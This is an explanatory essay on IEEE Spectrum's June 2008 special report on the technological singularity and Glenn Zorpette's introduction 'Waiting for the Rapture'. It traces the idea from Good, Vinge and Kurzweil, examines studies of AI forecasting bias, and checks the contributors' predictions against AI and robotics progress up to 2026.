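# Glenn Zorpette's "Waiting for the Rapture" and IEEE Spectrum's 2008 doubts about the singularity

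## What was IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, and what did it mean by the singularity?

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large association of engineers, published a special report on the singularity, a predicted period of very rapid, unpredictable change that begins when machines exceed human intelligence. The report opened with *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), a short essay by the editor Glenn Zorpette, followed by articles by neuroscientists, a roboticist, an economist and a philosopher, among others. Zorpette accepted that computers would become enormously powerful and that a machine would one day be conscious. But he disagreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that some people then alive would live indefinitely.

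### An engineers' magazine and its editor

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has roots going back to 1884 and is responsible for technical standards such as Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The editors of its magazine, IEEE Spectrum, call it the world's largest professional organization for engineering and applied science. The magazine dates from 1964, and its charter is to keep IEEE members informed about technology. The IEEE had more than 400,000 members by 2022, according to the magazine's staff page. Spectrum publishes news, features, opinion columns and special reports, which the IEEE distinguishes from the peer-reviewed journals of its technical societies. The singularity report was journalism of this kind, and editors chose its subjects and writers.

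Zorpette has a degree in electrical engineering from Brown University, according to the IEEE's biography *Glenn Zorpette*, but he made his career as a reporter and editor. He had held staff jobs at *Scientific American* and *Red Herring*, won a National Magazine Award, and reported from Iraq, Afghanistan and the South Pole, according to the technology trade show CES's own biography, also titled *Glenn Zorpette*. In 2008 he was *IEEE Spectrum*'s executive editor, the title given in KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), an August announcement of a conference for people interested in the singularity. Kurzweil was on the same list of speakers, so both men were due to speak at the conference four months after the essay came out.

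According to its catalogue record, *Waiting for the rapture* runs from page 32 to page 35 of volume 45, issue 6, and introduces the articles that follow. The closing article, on pages 76 to 82, is *Signs of the singularity* (2008) by Vernor Vinge, whose earlier writing had given the movement its name.

### Good's argument

The idea of the singularity is older than the name, and the IEEE had a small part in its history. In January 1963 the statistician I. J. Good spoke at the artificial intelligence sessions of the IEEE's winter meetings, and he developed the talks into a paper. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the paper's central passage and his footnote about the talks.

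Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process of intelligent machines designing still more intelligent ones an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good (1965) wrote in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

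If such a machine exists, it can by definition out-design people, but the definition doesn't determine how fast the cycle then runs. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. The times (2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on) add up to four years, so any number of generations fits within that period. Now suppose that improvements become harder to find just as quickly as the machines become better at finding them. Each redesign then takes two years, and progress continues at a steady pace without any explosion. Good's passage doesn't show which case is real. Even in the fast case, the result would be dramatic only if the gains from each generation stayed large.

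### Vinge's window

Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The published version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), quotes Good's argument and his estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in a remark about the ever faster progress of technology, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity because no one can extrapolate the plans of minds much better than their own.

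Vinge saw four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and hardware had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge concluded from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

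The trend helps predict the date only if one knows how much computing a brain does, and Vinge reported disagreement about that. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the hardware of the time might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". He also expected the software to be difficult and to involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would probably come only after hardware was well past the brain's power.

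Vinge thought the singularity could lead to human extinction, and he criticized Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool. But he also thought immortality would be achievable if everything went as well as anyone could hope.

### Kurzweil's two dates

The version that Zorpette criticized came twelve years later. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. His central premise, which he called the law of accelerating returns, was that technology improves exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, and that most forecasters wrongly picture it as adding a constant amount. He saw Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip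 doubled about every two years, as one instance of a broader trend. He held that the power of information technology in general was doubling about every year, which would multiply it by about a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty.

The timetable follows from that rate and from an estimate of the brain's computing power. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put that power at about ten quadrillion calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach it around 2010 and a thousand dollars to buy it by 2020. Better brain scanning would reveal how the brain works, giving effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. With this hardware and software, computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, and Kurzweil took a pass as a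 sign of human-level intelligence. The machines would then redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles. He set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

People usually quote the two dates as 2029 and 2045, as the research group AI Impacts does in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The group adds that the later date seems to rest largely on extrapolating hardware, together with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. This makes 2045 much less certain than its precision suggests, since one can accept the hardware projection and still reject the guess.

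Kurzweil predicted long life on the same schedule. Biotechnology would dramatically slow ageing in the 2010s. In the 2020s, robots the size of blood cells would begin to repair the body from inside, and eventually billions of them would scan the brain to back up its contents. Someone could then recreate the person's mind on a faster computer. This last step, called mind uploading, would let the mind go on without the body. Kurzweil was careful to promise that people would live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He was less careful when he quoted Good's famous passage at the head of a section, because he cut it off just before the condition about docility. A later chapter of the book does discuss the dangers of the technology.

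Vinge expected the first intelligence greater than human by 2030 at the latest, and he imagined that the world would be transformed within a month or two of its arrival, perhaps within days. Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity some sixteen years later, so 2029, rather than the later date, is the one to compare with Vinge's window. Zorpette's summary is closer to Vinge's view. In it, the singularity begins shortly after engineers build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence, and new generations of machines then follow one another in weeks or days.

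### Three claims in one word

By 2008, then, "the singularity" could mean any or all of the following:

- Machines will match people across about the full range of intellectual work. The usual name for such a machine is artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
- Intelligent machines will improve themselves very fast, in an intelligence explosion.
- People now alive will escape death, through medicine or through uploading.

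Kurzweil believed all three and linked them in a single timetable, but each can be true without the others. Machines might match people and then improve only at the pace of ordinary engineering, because building chip factories and testing new ideas takes time. An explosion might also start before machines match people at everything. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his argument relies only on the ability to design machines, so a system that was brilliant at that and mediocre at everything else could start one.

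Escape from death is the easiest of the three to separate from the others. Machines could surpass people and redesign themselves overnight while everyone kept dying at the usual ages, or sooner if Vinge's darker possibilities came true. A gene therapy that stopped ageing would also work even if computers never surpassed people. So a forecaster who is wrong about immortality may still be right about machine intelligence, and the reverse. Zorpette knew that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", and he aimed his essay at the version that kept it.

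He also wrote that the idea of a conscious machine was central to every version of the singularity. That is doubtful, because Good's argument only requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines. The machine does not need consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste or hear something. Consciousness does matter a great deal for uploading, since few people would count it as survival if the copy felt nothing.

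### Who wrote the issue

The editors invited people whose achievements and writing, on subjects from computer hardware to philosophy, had impressed them. Zorpette counted half a dozen, though his essay names nine outside writers and an intern on the magazine's staff. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), a mid-May announcement, also names Paul Wallich, who compiled a chart of the debate.

| Contributor | Background | Subject |
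|---|---|---|
| John Horgan | Science journalist | The brain and the puzzle of consciousness |
| Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi | Neuroscientists | Whether machines can be conscious |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist at MIT | The future of machine intelligence |
| Sally Adee | Journalism intern at the magazine | Efforts to map the brain |
| Robin Hanson | Economist | The economy after machines reach human intellect |
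| Richard Jones | Physicist and nanotechnology researcher | Tiny robots for repairing the body |
| Alfred Nordmann | Philosopher | Extrapolation from exponential growth |
| Bill Arnold | Semiconductor researcher | Shortcomings in singularitarian visions |
| Paul Wallich | Compiler of the "Who's Who" chart | Who believed in the singularity and who did not |
| Vernor Vinge | Computer scientist and novelist | Signs that the singularity is approaching |

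A singularitarian is a person who expects the singularity and usually welcomes it; Zorpette used the word mainly for believers in uploading. He wrote that, with a few exceptions, the contributors were not on record as either embracing or rejecting "singularity dogma". Vinge was an obvious exception, since the essay credits him with launching the modern movement. The finished issue still leaned towards doubt. Zorpette introduced Jones, Nordmann and Arnold as writers who would explain where singularitarian visions were short-sighted. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong" in its subheading. Koch, Tononi and Brooks were in between, confident that machines would one day be conscious but much less confident about uploading. Kurzweil, the main target, wrote none of the articles, so Vinge was the only prominent believer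 among the contributors.

Wallich's chart sorted people into true believers, atheists and agnostics. It listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a true believer, meaning someone who expected the singularity within thirty years. Bostrom objected that the same chart quoted him, correctly, as giving less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. Someone can take the singularity very seriously and still think it probably won't happen by a given date, which a label like "believer" doesn't make clear.

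The issue also carried a survey of well-known technologists and scientists. A blog post from the end of May, *The Singularity* (2008), names ten of them, including Gordon Moore of Intel, who formulated Moore's law, and the cognitive scientists Steven Pinker and Douglas Hofstadter. Only three of the ten expected a singularity within 70 years: John Casti, who built computer models of complex human systems, the software entrepreneur Eric Hahn, and Jim Fruchterman of the Benetech Initiative. The other seven did not expect one even by 2078, 33 years after Kurzweil's date of 2045. The editors chose whom to ask, so the ten are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

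## What does "Waiting for the Rapture" argue, and does the argument hold?

The survey recorded who doubted what, and by which date. Zorpette's introduction has no such figures, and most of his reasons concern the people who believe in the singularity rather than the machines they expect. He objects mainly to the timetable, so his conclusion is milder than his tone.

### The argument in order

"Waiting for the Rapture" begins with the wish to escape death, which Zorpette finds in every culture and age. He asks readers to remember that history when they consider the "creed" of the singularitarians, many of whom expect to upload themselves within several decades and then move from one mechanical body or virtual paradise to another.

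Zorpette next complains that science journalists are too credulous. He thinks editors lose some self-respect when they run a story about UFOs but not when they run one about the singularity, because accomplished people promote the idea. He objects that their accomplishments usually lie outside neuroscience and biology, which is a fair warning. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, a study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wrote that chief executives, physicists and mathematicians are generally no better than anyone else at forecasting AI, however eminent in their own fields. The warning applies to magazine editors too, as Zorpette partly admits by calling himself a "mere journalist".

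He then asks why such a journalist should question Kurzweil's promise of indefinite life. He answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." He adds that the believers extrapolate wildly, reason badly, misunderstand the brain and body, and choose dates near enough that they can hope to benefit.

Zorpette then changes tone. He thinks it a shame that people argue so much about avoiding death, because computers are about to become "stupendously powerful" and electronics will begin to merge with biology. One reader made the same complaint about the magazine in a June 2008 blog post, *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity*. He wrote that the contributors had directed their scorn at immortality, uploading and runaway AI, which he considered emotional distractions from the real issues.

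In the last part of the essay, Zorpette argues that consciousness arises only from biological processes in the brain, and that the brain is a computer, though a very odd one. He says the brain is also deterministic, meaning that its inputs and its own physics and chemistry completely determine what it does. He concludes that a machine can reproduce all of the brain's functions, including consciousness, and that the only open question is when.

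The argument depends little on determinism, since a machine with a random component could copy a brain with a random component just as well. It is harder to show that reproducing what a brain does would also reproduce what its owner feels. A computer that simulates a storm in full detail doesn't get wet, so Zorpette needs a further premise, that consciousness, unlike rain, consists in the processing itself. In *One Singular Sensation*, a *Scientific American* podcast from June 2008, Mirsky (2008) interviewed Zorpette and Horgan, and Zorpette described this premise as something that many people believe. Horgan suggested that the mind might be software that can run only in the material in which it evolved. Zorpette also quoted Brooks, who firmly believed that the brain is a machine but left open whether it is a computer, a doubt that Zorpette had not allowed for in his essay.

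Zorpette's objection is to the timing. He writes that people obsessed with their own mortality get no comfort from a computer that becomes conscious in 400 years. They want it "25 years from now at most". He calls that timetable a gross overestimate of the speed of technical progress and cites Horgan's article on how intricate the brain is.

### What Zorpette committed himself to

Zorpette's clearest dated claim is that no machine will be conscious by June 2033, 25 years after June 2008. He uses 400 years to illustrate a date too remote to console anyone. In the podcast he contrasted the 20 or 30 years of Vinge and Kurzweil with 300, 500 or 600 years, again without choosing a figure. Someone who expected a conscious machine in 2060 could therefore accept his whole argument.

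| Subject | Zorpette's position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Computers will become "stupendously powerful" | "The coming years" |
| Machine intelligence | No forecast | None |
| Conscious machines | They will come, but later than singularitarians think | Not by 2033 |
| Uploading | Unlikely in time for people alive in 2008 | A joke about 2058 |
| Indefinite life | Nobody alive in 2008 will have it | None |

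Zorpette ends the essay with a joke, inviting anyone who meets his uploaded mind in a virtual paradise in 50 years to say "I told you so."

Zorpette makes fun of the excitement about an intelligence explosion, but he never gives a date by which machines will or won't surpass people. This omission matters most for judging his argument, because neither a machine that outperformed every scientist in 2026 nor a long stall in AI would prove him right or wrong.

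His other claims are also hard to check. The claim that everyone alive in 2008 will die can be confirmed only after the last of them has died, well into the next century. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so that question may still be unsettled after 2033.

### What everyone knows

Taken literally, the appeal to what "we all know" conflicts with Zorpette's own statement that a lot of smart people accept the singularity in one form or another. A more charitable reading is that everybody in history has died by a fairly predictable age, so anyone who promises otherwise needs very good evidence. That is reasonable, but Kurzweil claimed that new medicine would change the conditions under which people had always died. Judging that claim requires examining the medicine, because past deaths can't show whether it will work.

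Zorpette mentions Kurzweil's book and film but none of the steps in Kurzweil's reasoning, such as the yearly doubling of computing power or the estimate of how much computing a brain does. An introduction can leave these matters to the articles that follow, and Zorpette leaves extrapolation to Nordmann and the brain to Horgan.

Kurzweil also found the articles inadequate. In October 2008 the magazine printed his letter, *The Singularity: The Last Word*. He praised the essays by Koch and Tononi, Brooks and Vinge, and agreed that including critics was sensible, but wished the editors had chosen "skeptics who do their homework". He wrote that Horgan cited his books but seemed not to have read them and ignored their main arguments. He had already given John Tierney of the *New York Times* much the same answer. *The Post-Humans Among Us* (2008), a blog post from June, quotes him as saying that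 the critics seemed to have heard only a superficial presentation of his ideas. The blogger conceded that this might be true but suspected that Kurzweil was fixed on one set of mechanisms and scenarios.

The complaint is a fair criticism of Zorpette's essay, but it doesn't support the forecast, since a critic can be right without doing the research. IEEE Spectrum later examined Kurzweil's record in more detail in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, which argued that his clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to refute. Readers can check those charges against the predictions, which they can't do with an appeal to common knowledge.

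Horgan gave a better reason for doubt in the podcast. In 1984 he had worked on a special issue of the same magazine that was full of forecasts about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One contributor, Frederick Hayes-Roth, expected computers to take over the work of doctors, lawyers, pilots and air traffic controllers, perhaps leaving people to be one another's psychotherapists. Zorpette said none of the forecasts had come true. This record is evidence that enthusiasts expect too much too soon, but it concerns what computers can do, and Zorpette's essay makes no forecast about that.

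### The rapture comparison

Some Christians believe in the rapture, a moment near the end of the world when Jesus carries the faithful up to heaven. The joke about a rapture for technologists comes from Ken MacLeod's 1998 science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division*. Shalizi took the title of his review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, from the novel. A reader also traced the phrase to MacLeod's novel in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion on The WELL with the two writers, whose joint novel is called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Zorpette's version, ten years after MacLeod's, was "the rapture of the geeks". Horgan, in his article for the same issue, credited the phrase to MacLeod and called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he later described the 2008 Singularity Summit,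 where he debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful".

Scholars of religion have made the comparison much more carefully. Robert Geraci has argued since 2006 that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarize the shared structure in four parts:

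- The world divides into two, with mind, machine and software on one side and body, biology and hardware on the other.
- Believers feel alienated from the world as it is, because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world, made of computation, will overcome these failings.
- AIs will live in it, along with people who have escaped death by uploading their minds.

Geraci and Robinson conclude that technologists who promise immortal uploaded minds are doing religious work and competing with traditional religions. The resemblance has limits, since they also mention the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who found such promises at odds with most Christian ideas of transcendence. The four parts describe Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions of the singularity well but fit Good's much less well, because his argument requires neither alienation from the body nor uploading.

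Even a perfect fit would only help explain why people find the idea attractive. It wouldn't show that the idea is false, because engineers could still build something that people hope for on religious grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made this objection to Horgan. The two first talked in 2008 on Bloggingheads.tv, where Horgan raised the religious comparison. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan later admitted that the conversation had gone badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. In fact, Yudkowsky thinks that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive and that its results will not be good by default.

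In that later interview Horgan again called the singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy and asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people". Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself lets it find another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is ½, all the later improvements add up to no more than the first one, and progress levels off. If *k* stays at 1.5, the tenth later improvement is more than fifty times as large as the first. The value of *k* depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapists whatever that value is, so their escapism is very little evidence about it.

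Yudkowsky is right about the logic, but most readers can't estimate *k* and have to rely partly on what others tell them, so the motives of those others matter. If singularitarians would believe in the singularity whether or not it was coming, their confidence is poor evidence that it is. The religious comparison gives readers a reason to discount that confidence, but it isn't evidence that the singularity won't come.

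### Forecasts and lifetimes

Zorpette's suspicion that the dates are too convenient is different, because researchers can test it. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named it the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to Kelly's post *The Maes-Garreau Point* on The Technium, Maes gave a talk in 1993 about people who had publicly predicted uploading, and each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy. Brooks retold the talk in a book, but Maes never wrote it up or kept the data. Kelly collected forecasts of the singularity himself and found that about half of the forecasters would live to see it if they lived to 100, which is weak support because the assumed lifespan is so generous.

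Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on forecasts of human-level AI. They had 95 dated forecasts and could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of them. If people choose dates just before their own deaths, the forecast dates should be close to the expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of the expected death. In Armstrong's earlier post *AI timeline predictions*, six of 37 were, or 16%, and the forecasts ranged from 41 years before the expected death to 184 years after it.

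They didn't calculate how many near matches chance alone would produce, so the 22% doesn't rule out a weak effect. Comparing forecasters' ages with their predictions is a better test. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older people would predict much shorter waits, about twenty years for a sixty-year-old and fifty for a thirty-year-old. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait in a later version of the data, which is practically zero.

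Armstrong and Sotala also reported in their 2012 study that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts, but this finding turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and some people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. The mistake doesn't affect the lifetime test, which uses only ages and dates.

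A different pattern remains. Of the 95 forecasts across both groups, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to disprove during the forecaster's career. This gives some support to Zorpette's distrust of forecasts of about 25 years, though for a reason unrelated to the fear of death.

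All these tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking may well have a stronger effect on forecasts of uploading or the singularity, which were the forecasts Zorpette had in mind. The only evidence about those is Maes's lost chart and Kelly's small collection. Whether Kurzweil's own forecasts fit the suspicion of wishful thinking depends on the lifespan one assumes. He turned 60 in 2008, so he would be 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, and 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. The first date fits the suspicion almost perfectly, but he derived it from estimates of computing power and progress in brain scanning, which others can check regardless of what he hoped for.

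### Intelligence without consciousness

Zorpette objects to the timetable because so little is known about how the brain produces consciousness. This counts against the singularity as a whole only if, as he claims, a conscious machine is central to every version. In the podcast, however, he said the "seminal event" was machines becoming far more intelligent than people, and consciousness "gets folded in" afterwards, on an assumption that nobody can explain. This is closer to what the main writers believed. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) defined the event as the creation of beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, without mentioning consciousness. Vinge had written in 1993 of machines that might "wake up", which may have encouraged Zorpette's reading. *Will machines outsmart man?* (Grossman, 2008) reported that Kurzweil told Horgan at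 the 2008 summit that the key was "amplifying intelligence".

Ignorance about the brain is also a weak basis for confidence that a conscious machine is far away. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs new ideas. They compare forecasting new ideas to guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. If a conscious machine requires an unknown discovery, Kurzweil had no good grounds for a precise date. Zorpette had good grounds to say so, but much weaker ones for calling 25 years a gross underestimate.

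The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the case for the singularity in a form that needs neither consciousness nor any hope of escaping death. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

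1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.

So there will be AI++ unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, so even Zorpette's 400 years would be roughly compatible with the argument.

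One of Chalmers's reasons for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Zorpette accepts most of this when he calls the brain a computer and its re-creation a matter of time. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that they can keep improving, a better version should produce AI+, but copying a brain might not lead any further. The third premise requires that more intelligent designers keep producing correspondingly more intelligent successors, which is close to Yudkowsky's question about *k*. Zorpette doesn't argue against the second or third premise, apart from mocking how quickly believers expect it all to happen.

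## What became of the doubts about machine intelligence?

Zorpette gave no date by which machines would match people, but several of his contributors either gave one or described what a machine would have to do first. By December 2026, many of their answers could be checked.

### Brooks's four tests

Rodney Brooks thought that machines would eventually match people. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), he argued that powerful AI would develop gradually, not in a sudden technological "big bang". Ordinary commercial and social pressures would make machines a little more intelligent with each generation, and people would change along with them. He strongly suspected that AGI would not arrive before 2030.

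According to the abridged text of his article in *The Singularity*, Brooks thought any true AGI would need four abilities:

- the object recognition of a 2-year-old
- the language of a 4-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old
- the social understanding of an 8-year-old

He thought that building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred, which means any time from 2018 to 2108.

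Machines have passed the first test, at least for photographs. *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008) proposed testing a machine for consciousness by having it describe a picture, and no program at the time came close to doing this well enough. The leading models of 2026 routinely name the objects in a photograph and explain what is going on. Machines have also passed the language test by a wide margin. The models can hold a long conversation, write a working program or draft a legal letter, and more than a billion people use AI.

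Dexterity is much further behind. Google DeepMind (November 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reported a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is useful factory work, but it is a single kind of job. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set it ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither result is close to the general skill of a six-year-old, who can button a coat, tie a shoelace, find a coin in a pocket without looking and handle unfamiliar objects.

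The social test is the hardest to judge. An eight-year-old who moves her brother's toy while he is out of the room knows that he will look for it in the old place. Language models can solve written puzzles of this sort. An eight-year-old can also notice that a friend is hiding disappointment and tell when a joke has gone too far, and solving written puzzles is weak evidence that a model can do the same.

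Brooks's forecast about 2030 has three years left. Since he required all four abilities, he will probably be right unless robots improve very quickly. He is less likely to be right if AGI means only the ability to do the full range of intellectual work, although machines have not clearly reached that either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

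In 2008 Vinge stood by his 1993 forecast of a singularity by 2030, barring catastrophes. Brooks, by contrast, expected none before that year.

### The technologists' answers

The magazine's survey asked for reasons as well as dates. Eight of the ten answers bear directly on machine intelligence.

| Respondent | When? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker | "Never, ever" | Being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely, and processing power isn't "pixie dust" |
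| Gordon Moore | Not for a long time, if at all | Machines may become cleverer than people but will still lack human hands and bodies |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Not in the next couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are far more complex than singularitarians think |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing | Never, as a runaway process | Intelligence depends on training and experience, and exponential growth uses up resources |
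| T. J. Rodgers, chip executive | Never | If singularities existed, people would have seen one by now |
| Gordon Bell, computer designer | Not within 70 years | The notion is basically right, but the steps that would keep growth exponential are unclear |
| John Casti | Within 70 years | The idea is scientifically and philosophically sound |
| Jim Fruchterman | Within 70 years | A major shift in the rate of technical change is plausible |

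No singularity had occurred by December 2026, so nobody in the table had yet been proved wrong about the date. Some of their reasons have held up better than others. Moore, who admitted he didn't know why he felt as he did, picked out the ability that has lagged. Pinker compared the singularity to domed cities and jet packs, which futurists had promised in his childhood but which never arrived. That was a fair reason for caution in 2008, when there was little to examine except forecasts, but it is a poor one now that people can examine the machines. Hawkins expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon, and denied only that their intelligence would run away, so evidence of great ability doesn't count against him.

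Nine years later, IEEE Spectrum returned to the question in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). Kurzweil repeated his date of 2029 for human-level AI. Nick Bostrom thought a small number of decades was a credible estimate, with great uncertainty either way. The psychologist Gary Marcus guessed it would take 20 to 50 years for machines to read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people.

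Brooks had moved a long way in the other direction. He now expected to wait "well over 100 years", perhaps many hundreds, and 50 to 100 years for a machine comparable to a dog. Part of the change comes from the question, which he rewrote to ask about machines recognizably as intelligent *and as conscious* as people. But he was also pessimistic about intelligence alone. In an essay from that September, Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first course, to show how far AI was from being able to improve itself. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. His cautious 2008 forecast has therefore proved more accurate than his confident 2017 one.

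### Extending a curve

Nordmann thought the whole case for the singularity rested on careless extrapolation. He doubted that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered less. Such comparisons depend heavily on which inventions one lists. One reader commented under the article that he had shared Nordmann's impression until he drew up a list of changes since about 1957.

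Nordmann made a stronger argument about Moore's law. The law had predicted chips so well partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. No other field had such a plan, yet singularitarians applied the same curve to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind. His example was devices that send signals from a person's brain to a computer. They sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020.

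This reasoning is fragile because two data points fit exponential and linear growth equally well. The rate had grown twentyfold in four years. If it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would have reached 16,000 bits a minute in 2014, or some 2,000 letters, which is much faster than anyone talks. If it had instead kept adding 38 bits every four years, it would have been under 200 bits a minute in 2020. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* a record of 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of conversation, using electrodes implanted in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly. So the enthusiasts were too optimistic about the date, though the technology got much better.

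The chip industry, where the contributor Bill Arnold worked, had its own reasons to doubt that Moore's law could continue indefinitely. *FAB Expectations*, an October 2008 article from the professional optics society SPIE, described the physical limit. Manufacturers were shrinking the features on a chip to about 0.7 of their previous width every two years, and no feature can be smaller than an atom. The article predicted that features would reach atomic scale, around one nanometre, in the mid-2040s. By its own figures, though, the 37-nanometre features of 2008 would shrink to about one nanometre by 2028, after ten such steps. The article also quoted Moore's view that cost would end the trend before physics did.

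People still disagree about whether Moore's law has ended. In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks declared it over for silicon after a "solid fifty year run". ASML, which makes the machines that print chips and so has an interest in the answer, maintains in *Moore's Law* that it still holds.

The dispute matters less for AI than people in 2008 would have guessed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Ho and colleagues had estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, gives a yearly factor of about 1.4. Pinker was right that processing power alone wouldn't be enough. But AI progress did not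 slow when chip progress did, contrary to what critics of the curve had led readers to expect. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test the algorithms.

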